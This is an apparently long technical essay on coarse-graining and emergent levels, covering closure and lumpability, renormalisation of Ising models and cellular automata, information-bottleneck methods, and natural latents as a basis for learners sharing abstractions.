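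Full permutation symmetry guarantees that the number of up spins is closed, but it doesn't guarantee that the energy is. Two different numbers of up spins could have the same energy but different probabilities for future energies. With equal interactions and no external field, the energy is closed too, because arrangements with the same energy differ only by permuting the spins or reversing all of them.

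### Trivial closure and the lattice of closed levels

An uninteresting feature can have a gap of zero. The constant feature and the full micro state always pass, and pure noise passes too. Suppose X consists of a complicated process and an independent series of coin tosses. The tosses are closed because nothing in the system helps to predict them. A record of them looks just like a record of the coin chain's blocks, which are not closed.

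Several researchers have concluded that an account of emergent levels needs more than closure. Erik Hoel objects in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) that a level can be entirely consistent with the micro level and still make no causal contribution of its own, and he gives an example. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that merging every state into one satisfies criteria of consistency. They also require some chosen property of the description to improve, but they leave the choice to whoever applies the definition. A review, *Emergence* (2025), finds it unclear how the closures relate to novelty, another common way to define emergence.

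Rosas and colleagues' own remedy is to compare the features' epsilon-machines instead of the features themselves. They call two features *computationally equivalent* if their epsilon-machines are the same up to labels. Noise is then equivalent to a constant, because both have one causal state. Two copies of a process also count as one.

Seven partitions of the two-molecule box are lumpable. The full arrangement, the count, the parity of the count and one other partition all have the same two-state machine, which alternates between odd and even. The position of the first molecule, the position of the second and the constant feature all have a one-state machine. The seven closed descriptions therefore involve only two different computations, one of which is trivial. But classifying the descriptions by machine discards distinctions that an observer might care about. For example, the count carries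 more information about the gas than its parity does, and a molecule's position carries some information while the constant feature carries none.

Closed descriptions are also ordered from the most detailed to the least. One example is a random walk on a network made of communities, where all links inside communities have one weight and all links between communities have another. The walker's current community is closed, and so is the size of that community. The three nested levels are then the node, the community and its size.

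Closed levels are not always nested, as with the partitions {a, b}, {c} and {a, c}, {b} of the earlier three-state chain. Strongly lumpable partitions form a *lattice*, so any two of them have a unique finest lumpable partition coarser than both and a unique coarsest one finer than both. We get the first by merging all overlapping blocks, and the second by running partition refinement with both partitions as the target. A lattice can have many branches, which matters for whether different learners should agree.

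Rosas and colleagues go further and describe the closed levels as a sublattice of all coarse-grainings, but two closed features don't always form a closed pair, as a sublattice would require. Consider a system of three bits, u, v and w. At each tick, u and w take new values from independent fair coin tosses, and v becomes 1 if the new u differs from the old w, and 0 otherwise. Each of u and v is pure noise on its own, so each is closed. But knowing the current w lets us predict whether the next u and v will be equal, and the history of u and v doesn't reveal w. The pair therefore has a gap of 1 bit, which we can close only by adding w, and that restores the full state. Testing a network's features one at a time therefore doesn't show whether they are closed together.

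The transition probabilities are known in all these examples. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theory to data from large systems is not straightforward, mainly because the epsilon-machines may be very large and hard to estimate. Lumping algorithms can find the closed levels of an epsilon-machine, but only once someone has reconstructed it. Searching through features directly soon becomes impractical, since 10 states have 115,975 partitions and 20 states have about 52 trillion. Rosas suggests using known symmetries to find closed levels in practice, which would avoid the search, but a trained network's symmetries are rarely known.

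## Renormalisation: which details survive repeated coarse-graining

Closure concerns one system and one description of it, so it does not explain why systems with very different microscopic physics can need the same few quantities. Shalizi and Moore left this question open for temperature. A partial answer comes from the *renormalisation group*, a method physicists use to follow how a model changes as they describe the system more and more coarsely. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into two operations. Coarse-graining removes the finest details or averages over them, and rescaling changes the units so that we can compare the coarser system with the original. If the result is a model of the same form with new parameters, we can repeat the step and track how the parameters change.

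### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the Ising chain, a row of spins that are each +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + ...),

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature. The larger K is, the more often neighbours agree.

To remove s₂, we add up the contributions of its two possible values:

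exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)).

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would also distinguish only these two cases, and would make agreement e^(2K′) times as likely as disagreement. The two expressions therefore match, apart from a constant factor, if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. This is the same as

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

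Removing every second spin leaves another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Starting from K = 1, repeated steps give:

| Steps | Coupling | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.662 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.350 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.114 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 51% |

The remaining spins have exactly the same joint probabilities as before. The coupling weakens only because neighbours in the new chain were two spacings apart in the old one. The *correlation length*, the distance over which agreement between spins fades, is −1/ln(tanh K) spacings. It falls from 3.67 to 1.84 spacings in the first step, but each new spacing is twice as long, so the actual distance is unchanged.

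### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A *fixed point* is a set of parameters that a step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they all agree. Near zero, a step roughly squares the coupling, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. A parameter that shrinks like this is *irrelevant* at that fixed point. Near the other fixed point, t = e^(−2K) is easier to follow, because it is zero when K is infinite. Each step roughly doubles t, so t is *relevant* there. At any temperature above zero, repeated steps eventually take the chain to the fixed point of independent spins.

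On a two-dimensional square grid, the Ising model has a phase transition at coupling K ≈ 0.441. With a weaker coupling, the spins look independent at large scales, and with a stronger one, most point the same way. At the transition itself, patches of aligned spins occur at every size, and a suitable renormalisation scheme leads to a third fixed point. The only relevant changes there are moving the temperature away from its critical value and applying a magnetic field. Other details, such as weak additional interactions between more distant spins, fade with repeated coarse-graining.

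Different systems can therefore approach the same fixed point and behave alike at large scales, which physicists call *universality*. Near the transition, the correlation length grows as the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power −ν. The critical exponent ν is 1 for the two-dimensional Ising model on both square and triangular grids, although the critical coupling is 0.441 on the first and 0.275 on the second. In three dimensions, a fluid near its critical point and a magnet whose spins favour one axis both have ν ≈ 0.63.

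In universality, nature itself makes details unimportant, but only for certain questions. The temperature at which a particular magnet loses its magnetisation depends on the details that universality leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues also point out that universality is usually less striking when correlations extend only a short way, as they do away from critical points.

### Why two dimensions need truncation

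Suppose we colour the square grid like a chessboard and remove the spins on the black squares. Each removed spin has four neighbours, so summing over its values leaves the factor 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)). This factor takes one value if all four neighbours agree, another if three agree and a third if they split evenly. Couplings between nearest neighbours among the remaining spins can't reproduce these values on their own.

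The exact result needs three kinds of coupling. At K = 0.441, the coupling between nearest remaining spins is 0.275, the coupling between spins on opposite sides of a removed one is 0.137, and the interaction among all four spins around a removed one has strength −0.036. The next step starts from this more complicated model and creates further couplings over longer distances. Unlike the chain's family of models, this family isn't closed under the procedure. According to Greenspan and colleagues, cutting off the extra couplings by hand makes the model local again but no longer preserves observable quantities exactly.

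The choice of what to cut matters. If we keep only the coupling of 0.275 and repeat the procedure, the coupling always shrinks and the phase transition disappears. Maris and Kadanoff, in a 1978 paper that *Multilevel Generative Samplers for Investigating Critical Phenomena* (2025) cites for the first step, added the two pair couplings together and dropped the four-spin interaction. This gives

K′ = (3/8) ln cosh 4K,

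which has a fixed point at K ≈ 0.507 and gives ν ≈ 0.93. Both figures are surprisingly close to the exact 0.441 and 1, since exact removal of spins has no critical fixed point at all. At such a point, spins would have to be as strongly correlated at √2 times any given distance as at the distance itself, but at the critical temperature correlations fall as the distance to the power −1/4. Other schemes avoid this problem by replacing each block of spins with a new spin, set for example by majority vote.

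### Closed models and closed processes

Renormalisation usually acts on the equilibrium probabilities of a system's arrangements, and its flow goes from one model to another, whereas lumpability concerns how a single system changes over time. The Ising chain shows that a coarse-graining can work perfectly for the equilibrium probabilities but fail to be lumpable.

We now let the chain evolve by *Glauber dynamics*, the same one-spin-at-a-time updates as in the ring of eight spins. With K = 1, the selected spin becomes +1 with probability 98% if both neighbours are +1, and 2% if both are −1. We remove both neighbours of every spin we keep, so two arrangements with identical remaining spins can have very different futures. Although the remaining spins form an exact Ising chain at any one moment, how they evolve depends on the removed spins, and their past gives only partial information about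 those.

Equilibrium probabilities don't determine a system's dynamics, because different dynamics can share them. For example, a magnet might evolve by flipping single spins or by swapping neighbouring ones, which conserves the number pointing up. *Dynamical renormalisation* therefore coarse-grains the laws of motion and rescales time as well as distance. If the correlation length doubles, the time the system takes to settle grows by a factor of 2^z. In the two-dimensional Ising model, z is about 2.17 for flips and 3.75 for swaps, so the settling time grows about 4.5-fold with flips and 13-fold with swaps. Systems with the same equilibrium exponents can thus belong to different dynamical classes, depending on what they conserve.

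### Eliminated variables return as memory and noise

In the 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed how to write an exact equation for a few chosen variables of a system after eliminating the rest. A system with two variables is enough to see how this works:

x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + 0.4y_t

y_{t+1} = 0.2x_t + 0.5y_t

To describe x alone, we substitute the second equation into the first again and again, until only the starting value of y remains:

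x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + 0.08x_{t−1} + 0.04x_{t−2} + 0.02x_{t−3} + ... + 0.4(0.5)ᵗ y₀.

The influence of y now appears as a memory term, which depends on earlier values of x, plus a term that depends on y₀. An observer who doesn't know y₀ has to treat the second term as noise. If y had no influence on x, both terms would vanish and the present x would be enough to predict future x. If the effect of past values on y decayed faster, the memory would be shorter. Nearly decomposable systems have short memory for the same reason, since their hidden details settle quickly.

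Memory alone does not prevent informational closure, because the memory term can be computed from the past of x. A closure gap requires noise that the micro past helps to predict but the macro past does not. This example has no such noise, because x₀ and x₁ together determine y₀. In a gas, a few measured quantities generally can't determine the enormous number of eliminated variables. The Mori–Zwanzig equation exists for any choice of variables, so the test of a choice is how long the equation's memory lasts and how large its noise is.

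### When coarse-graining the theory agrees with coarse-graining the system

Rosas and colleagues relate computational closure to renormalisation by treating the epsilon-machine at each level as the theory of that level. If a feature is computationally closed, coarse-graining the micro theory gives the same result as building a new theory from the coarse record. The three-state chain whose coarse record had infinitely many causal states fails this test. The comparison doesn't require the coarse machine to have the same form as the micro one, so it doesn't by itself produce a flow with fixed points and exponents.

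Work on cellular automata comes closer to combining renormalisation with a test of dynamics. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied the 256 elementary rules, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map from each block to one coarse cell. They required that, from every starting arrangement, running the original rule for N ticks and then applying the map gives exactly the same result as applying the map and then running a coarse rule for one tick. This is lumpability for a deterministic system observed every N ticks, with the additional requirement that the coarse system is also a cellular automaton.

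Rule 150 illustrates the condition. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Over two ticks, a cell's new value counts its old value three times, each adjacent cell twice and each cell two places away once. Counting a cell twice doesn't change whether the total is odd, so the adjacent cells cancel. If we keep every second cell and look every second tick, the remaining cells therefore follow rule 150. This makes rule 150 a fixed point, as are the seven other elementary rules that only add cell values in this way. If we look every tick instead, the remaining cells are not self-contained, because their next values depend on the removed neighbours.

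Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, which Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect could also be coarse-grained with more computing power. Exact lumpability is rare among random Markov chains because continuous probabilities must match by luck, but a deterministic rule has no such probabilities. If a coarse cell has only two values, two outcomes that must agree have about an even chance of doing so. There are also many maps to try, including 65,534 non-constant ones for blocks of four cells.

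Some successful coarse-grainings retain very little. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but a map that sends the block 01010 to 1 and every other five-cell block to 0 turns it into rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 in one step. This works because rule 110 never produces 01010, which can appear only in the starting arrangement. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the pair's first report on this project, describes rules 18, 54 and 126 as reducing to rule 0 as well. The figure of 240 therefore does not mean that 240 rules have an informative coarse description.

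Rule 146 is a better example. It produces patterns that look random, but if a coarse cell is 1 only when three adjacent cells are all 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which blocks of 1s shrink steadily from their edges. Changing one small segment of the original row can alter the fine pattern over an ever larger area without changing any coarse cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this kind of detail "relevant" because it affects the fine dynamics, even though the coarse description can ignore it. In renormalisation, "relevant" usually suggests that the coarse description must keep the detail.

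### Choosing blocks by what they reveal about distant regions

Physicists often choose block variables by intuition. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a neural network to choose them. The network summarises a small block of a system in a few new variables, and training maximises the mutual information between those variables and the block's surroundings. The surroundings exclude a buffer zone around the block, so recording purely local patterns doesn't help. This resembles the search for causal states, with distant regions in place of the future. It is also close to Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions summarise the information that matters far away.

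For blocks of four spins in the two-dimensional Ising model, the network weighted every spin equally, which is the familiar majority vote. Dimers, which are links that cover a grid so that each point belongs to exactly one, were a harder task. The useful large-scale variables there are quantities that behave like electric fields, and the network found them without being given the mathematics that connects them to the dimers. It also ignored pairs of strongly linked spins that the researchers had added as a distraction. By repeating the procedure up to four times on Ising grids of 128 by 128 spins, the researchers located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated the exponent ν as 1.0 ± 0.15.

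Koch-Janusz and Ringel also found that training such networks in the usual way, to reproduce the probabilities of the data, produced quite different variables for the dimers. A network can therefore compress data well without renormalising it, and its training objective affects whether it finds the large-scale variables.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explain why information about distant regions picks out relevant quantities. They use the *information bottleneck*, which looks for a summary H of a block V that minimises

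I(V;H) − βI(H;E),

where E is the distant region and β sets how much information about it is worth. When β is small, the best summary retains nothing. Above a threshold it starts to record one feature, and at higher thresholds it adds others. For systems that a field theory describes, they show that with a wide buffer the first feature corresponds to the most relevant local quantity in the renormalisation sense. Correlations of this quantity fade most slowly with distance, so far from the block it accounts for almost all the information that remains. Numerical solutions for a critical Ising model on a cylinder three spins around matched the prediction closely, and the feature was the magnetisation at the edge of the block.

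In a chain where only neighbouring spins interact, a block's two end spins carry all its information about the rest of the system, so a majority vote over a long block is a poor summary. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) calculates the mutual information exactly for a chain in which one new spin summarises a block.

*Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) describes a network designed to meet a different criterion, that the discarded variables be independent of one another. In each cell of the grid, the network separates one coarse variable from three discarded ones, which it keeps so that the step can be reversed.

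The information bottleneck also requires a choice. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that most forms of renormalisation need an order in which to eliminate details, whereas the bottleneck requires specifying what the summary should be informative about. In a magnet, distant regions are a natural target because distance has an obvious meaning.

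### What survives a change of scheme

Someone has to choose the blocks, the rule for summarising them and the *cutoff*, the finest scale the description retains, so the results of renormalisation could reflect the observer as much as the system. We can check this with the Ising chain by keeping every third spin instead of every second. Different spins remain, and the rule becomes tanh K′ = (tanh K)³, which changes a coupling of 1 to 0.474 instead of 0.662. But near the zero-temperature fixed point, t still grows by the same factor that lengths shrink by, which is now three instead of two, so its exponent is 1 in both cases.

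| Quantity | Same system, different scheme | Different system in the same universality class |
|---|---|---|
| Critical exponents | Same | Same |
| Critical temperature | Same | Usually different |
| Couplings after one step | Usually different | Usually different |

Block variables also depend on the scheme, though in a magnet many reasonable choices are noisy versions of the same thing, the local magnetisation.

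Different schemes agree on exponents only if they preserve the large-scale behaviour and the calculation is exact. If K is −1, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Keeping every second spin changes the coupling to +0.662, the same value that K = +1 would give, so the new chain doesn't show whether the original neighbours tended to agree. Keeping every third spin gives −0.474, which keeps the sign. Truncation also makes the exponents depend on the scheme, as the estimate of 0.93 for ν shows, so comparing several schemes is a useful check on an approximate exponent.

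Even the number of parts in an interaction can depend on the coarse-graining scheme. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) gives an example with three spins whose probabilities depend only on the product s₁s₂s₃. Any two spins are independent, but the three together depart from independence by 0.823 bits. If we keep s₁ and record only whether s₂ and s₃ are equal, all 0.823 bits appear as dependence between two variables. If we instead record whether s₂ and s₃ are both +1, only 0.261 bits remain. A pairwise interaction at a coarse level therefore doesn't imply that the underlying mechanism is pairwise.

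Universality thus supports only the claim that observers who use different good coarse-graining schemes will agree on exponents and on how many parameters are relevant. They may still describe the system with different variables and couplings.

### Renormalising learned features

Some learned features match a relevant quantity. *Multilevel Generative Samplers for Investigating Critical Phenomena* cites 2017 work by Carrasquilla and Melko in which a network classified the phases of the Ising model, and its output was strongly correlated with the magnetisation. That task practically requires the magnetisation, so the match is weak evidence about what networks learn from other tasks.

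*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) claims more generally that training and network structure renormalise the input data, and that a network's knowledge corresponds to the data's macroscopic features. The dimer experiment is a reason for caution, because networks trained there with a standard objective learned different variables. Successive layers can discard detail and still keep the details that fade at large scales.

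A network's features also have no obvious equivalent of distance. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, observe that machine learning lacks "a precise, let alone a canonical, notion" of scale. They choose one for very wide networks that are only weakly non-linear. Their method splits a network's output into *modes*, which are independent patterns of variation across the inputs, and ranks them by variance. With P training examples and a noise level κ, the simplest version of the theory predicts that the network learns a fraction

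λ/(λ + κ/P)

of a mode with variance λ. It learns high-variance modes almost completely and hardly learns low-variance ones. If the variance of the k-th mode falls as 1/k², four times as much data doubles the number of modes the network can learn.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues eliminate the low-variance modes and rescale the rest, which lets them classify changes to the theory as relevant or irrelevant. With large amounts of data, the networks they study approach a common kind of fixed point at which the non-linear corrections no longer matter. This is a form of universality in how performance improves with data, but it doesn't imply that different networks share features, because the modes depend on the architecture and the data.

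*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies block variables to *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The study combined 500 neurons into 250 blocks, calculated two couplings before and after, and fitted a linear map between them near the point where grokking occurs. Both directions grew under the map, so both counted as relevant. The usual evidence for universality is that most directions shrink, but neither did here. The study adapts blocking and the flow of couplings from physics but not rescaling, so its growth rates are hard to compare with critical exponents.

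Greenspan and colleagues propose a broader programme for interpretability. They compare renormalisation with the way sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features, can divide a broad "scientist" feature into features for individual scientists when the autoencoder is larger. They aim to prove that changes confined to the discarded features can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Such a bound would be valuable even without universality, and they see no fundamental reason why neural networks must have the fixed points that universality requires. They also warn of *dangerously irrelevant* features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, so a small contribution at the coarse level doesn't show that a feature is safe to ignore.

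## Whether closure picks out the same abstractions for every learner

Universality gives observers the same exponents but leaves them free to describe a system with different variables. To conclude that learners will share their features, we need a longer argument. The strongest one that closure and causal states can support has five steps:

1. Learners in the same world come to predict the same observations equally well.
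2. Each learner keeps only what prediction needs.
3. The smallest set of states that predicts optimally is unique.
4. Learners with too little capacity for those states compress them further, to a closed level.
5. There is essentially one such level.

If all five steps held, we could work out the shared features from the system alone. Step 3 is a theorem that holds under certain conditions. Steps 1, 2 and 4 hold for only some learners, and step 5 is false.

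### Equal scores, spare memory and hidden states

Two learners can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Two weather forecasters, for example, can have the same average score because one is poor at predicting rain and the other is poor at predicting wind. But the closer both get to the best possible score, the less their predictions can differ. If a forecaster's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the gap between its average score and the best possible average measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. Two forecasters with small gaps must therefore also be close to each other. This argument assumes that both learners observe the same things, whereas a network that sees only text and one that sees only video are predicting different processes.

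A prediction score doesn't penalise a learner for remembering too much. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study models of how an environment turns an agent's actions into outcomes. One valid model stores the entire history, which they compare to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. Limited memory discourages storing so much, but a large network can still store much more than its task requires.

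Training may still favour agreement. Ziyin and Chuang analyse a class of deep linear networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. Most of the solutions that minimise the training error do not share a representation. Yet stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds only solutions that do, up to a rotation, even when the networks differ in width, depth and data. Here the agreement comes from the training method rather than from what is needed for prediction.

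Causal states are unique only among *predictive* models, whose current state gives no information about the future beyond what the history gives. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove that merging equivalent states turns every such model of an environment into the epsilon-transducer. Other models have hidden states that cannot be determined from the history. Merging equivalent states in these models often doesn't produce the smallest possible model, and reducing them further can require negative "probabilities", which give correct predictions but make the states very hard to interpret. "Smallest" also becomes ambiguous, because the model with the fewest states may not have the lowest entropy.

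A learner has to work out its current state from what it has observed, so its working memory belongs to the predictive class, but its fixed parameters don't have to. A network could encode a source's two hidden states in its weights and compute infinitely many beliefs about them in its activity. Whether it has "the" minimal states would then depend on whether a researcher examined the weights or the activity.

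### Compressing without closing

A learner that is short of memory wants to keep whatever predicts best, and the best choice may not be closed. Here is a chain in which it isn't:

| From / to | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the learner can store one of only two values and wants to predict the next state. The blocks {a, b} and {c} are closed, but they are useless for this, since c comes next with probability 0.2 whatever the present state. The blocks {a, c} and {b} are not closed, because a leads to b with probability 0.1 and c leads to b with probability 0.2. But they retain 0.277 of the 0.286 bits that the exact state gives about the next one, so the learner should choose them over the closed pair.

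There is a good reply to this example. The blocks {a, c} and {b} have a one-step gap of only 0.009 bits, so they are nearly closed, and this is no accident. If Z is a function of the state X, the predictive information that Z loses is I(X; X′|Z), where X′ is the next state. The next block Z′ is a function of X′, so

I(X; Z′|Z) ≤ I(X; X′|Z).

The left side is the one-step gap. A summary that loses little information about the whole next state is therefore always nearly closed.

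With this inequality, a weaker version of step 4 still holds for learners that have almost enough memory and try to predict everything. The inequality guarantees little when the summary loses a lot. It guarantees nothing for a learner that predicts only a narrow target, because a summary can predict the target very well but its own future poorly. Near-closure, like approximate lumpability, also does not guarantee a unique summary.

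### Two independent bits

The three-state chain with two incompatible lumpable partitions is a counterexample to step 5. A system of two independent bits, U and V, shows what this means for learners. At each tick, U flips with probability 0.1 and V with probability 0.2.

The chance that U flips does not depend on V or on anything in the past, so U is exactly closed. So is V, for the same reason. Neither is a function of the other, and knowing one tells us nothing about the other. A third feature, which records whether the two bits are equal, is closed as well. It changes when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 from every state. A bit that flips with probability p gives 1 − h(p) bits of information about its own next value, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p:

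| Feature | Chance of changing | Information about its next value |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| V | 0.2 | 0.278 bits |
| Whether U = V | 0.26 | 0.173 bits |

These three features are the only lumpable partitions apart from the full state and the constant feature. Treating features with the same epsilon-machine as equivalent still leaves three, because they flip at different rates. Ten independent bits would have at least 1,023 closed one-bit features, since the parity of any non-empty selection of the bits is closed.

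Consider a learner that can store one bit. If its reward is for predicting the whole next state, it should keep U, which retains more information than any other way of splitting the four states in two. If its reward is for predicting V, it should keep V. Both learners predict as well as their memory allows, and both keep a closed feature, but nobody could translate one feature into the other. (The runner-up for the first learner is not closed at all. A bit that singles out one of the four states, such as U = V = 1, retains 0.291 bits, slightly more than V does.)

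Even with more memory, learners may not store the same features. One might store U and V, while another stores U and whether U equals V. They hold exactly the same information, but a researcher who compared their features one by one would find only one match. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes information theory as "largely agnostic about the internal organization of conceptual representations", and these two learners are a simple example.

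The best defence of step 5 is to fix the target, because partition refinement then gives a unique answer. For the target U the answer is U, and for V it is V. If the target is whether both bits are 1, the answer is the full state, because the other three states lead to that outcome with different probabilities (0.18, 0.08 and 0.02). But the abstraction then depends on the learner's goals as well as on the system. Rosas and colleagues don't single out one level either, and take the whole lattice of closed levels as the blueprint of a system.

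### How far shared goals, costs and timescales help

Learners with different goals can still choose the same feature, as long as their goals don't differ too much. For example, a one-bit learner that wants to predict both bits but values information about V more will still keep U until V matters about 1.9 times as much, because U is that much more predictable.

A penalty on storage has a similar effect. If the penalty for storing a bit equals 0.4 bits of predictive information, every learner that values both bits equally will keep U and drop V. With a penalty below 0.278 it will keep both, and above 0.531 neither. Learners with different penalties therefore don't conflict, because any feature kept under a higher penalty is also kept under a lower one. But reading errors can divide learners, since one that misreads U more than one time in eight and uses only its present reading does better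 with V.

Separated timescales do more to make learners agree. Five ticks ahead, the present value of U gives 0.079 bits of information about U's future value, while the present value of V gives 0.0044 bits about V's. V would have to matter 18 times as much as U to a learner to displace it. At ten ticks the ratio is more than 300. Learners that plan far ahead will therefore tend to agree on the slowest variables, even if their goals differ a lot. A learner rewarded only for predicting V at the next tick is an exception, however large the ratio is.

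### Natural latents

Another approach drops the assumption that learners keep only what they need. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a counterpart of one of its own concepts, however differently that model is organised. Their problem comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two theories can make all the same predictions but have quite different internal structures.

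Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model may also contain *latents*, variables that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

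The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, with two well-separated regions as the parts. We can measure the temperature with a thermometer in either region. Once we know it, we can learn practically nothing more about the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

The central result is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let Λ mediate, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For any given value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so Λ′ has just one value for each value of Λ.

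A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so every mediator determines it, and it determines every redundant latent. It is therefore the smallest explanation of what the parts share and the largest quantity that each part determines. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, their latents are relabellings of each other.

The *translation theorem* follows. Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the result above. For the "only if" part, X₁ is itself a mediator, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once we know it, and the same is true of X₂. Bob could use either as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of each and therefore satisfy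 redundancy.

The theorem's guarantee holds even if Bob also stores any amount of useless detail. This is a major advantage over the five-step argument, which works only if he discards that detail.

### Approximation, and what the theorem assumes

Real parts of the world rarely determine a latent exactly. Suppose that knowing Λ leaves up to ε_med bits of mutual information between the parts, and that Λ′ has an entropy of up to ε_red bits given either part. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

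H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the translation. They give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch predicts the first median with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then says that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. (The true figure is about 0.04.)

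How we divide the world into parts affects the error bound. We can estimate a die's bias quite well from any 999 of 1,000 rolls, but the bound grows with the number of parts. Treating the rolls as two batches of 500 therefore gives a much tighter bound than treating each roll as a separate part.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on what the two parts are and to assign them exactly the same probabilities, since it allows approximation only in the mediation and redundancy conditions. Bob's latent must also account for all the dependence between the parts, but a trained network might predict well without any identifiable set of features that does so. Even then, the theorem shows only that Alice's latent is *some* function of Bob's, and that function could be very hard to compute. For example, the theorem would still hold if Bob's latent were encrypted.

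Wentworth and Lorell are more tentative about whether learners will use natural latents. They suggest, plausibly but without proof, that a system with limited bandwidth between its inputs and predictions should favour the smallest mediator, and that a system that has to cope with missing inputs should favour redundant quantities.

Natural latents also may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from each part alone and the parts are independent once we know it. Suppose the parts are the present and next states of the two-bit system. Every state can follow every other, so only a constant can be read with certainty from each part. But successive states resemble each other, and knowing a constant doesn't make them independent. These parts therefore have no exact natural latent, and the theorem does not guarantee that the learner that keeps U will agree with the learner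 that keeps V.

A large difference in timescales changes this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if one component of a Markov chain almost never changes over T steps while the rest mixes thoroughly, that component is approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. For example, if U flips with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the state ten ticks later leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the original U, and only 0.00003 bits of V's influence remain. Anyone who can fully explain how the two states are related must then know U almost completely.

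### Redundant features and closed features

A feature can be closed without being redundant, and redundant without being closed.

Parity under rule 150 is closed because it never changes. But if every arrangement of the cells is equally likely and one cell is hidden, that cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so the visible cells give no information about the parity. A learner that always misses one cell can only guess the parity, however large the ring is. Parity also isn't needed to explain correlations between the cells, since there are none until the parity is known.

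The choice of parts matters here too. If the parts are the whole ring now and the whole ring a hundred ticks later, either one is enough to determine the parity. The parity still isn't a natural latent, because the rule carries over much more than parity from one time to the other.

For the opposite case, imagine 100 coins with a shared bias. At each tick, the chance of heads is either 90% for all of them or 10% for all of them. After all the coins are tossed, the first coin sets the bias for the next tick, to 90% if it landed heads and 10% if it landed tails. The coins are independent given the present bias, and any 99 of them, or either half, reveal it almost with certainty. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent, but it is not closed. Given only the bias's history, the next bias is uncertain, with a 0.1 probability of changing, whereas the first coin's toss determines it. The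 toss therefore adds h(0.1), or 0.469 bits, of information about the next bias.

The bias changes at random exactly as often as U does in the two-bit system, so records of the two would look the same, although only one of them is closed. Two learners could therefore agree on the bias as a concept and translate it perfectly, even though someone watching a single coin could predict the bias better than either learner could from its past.

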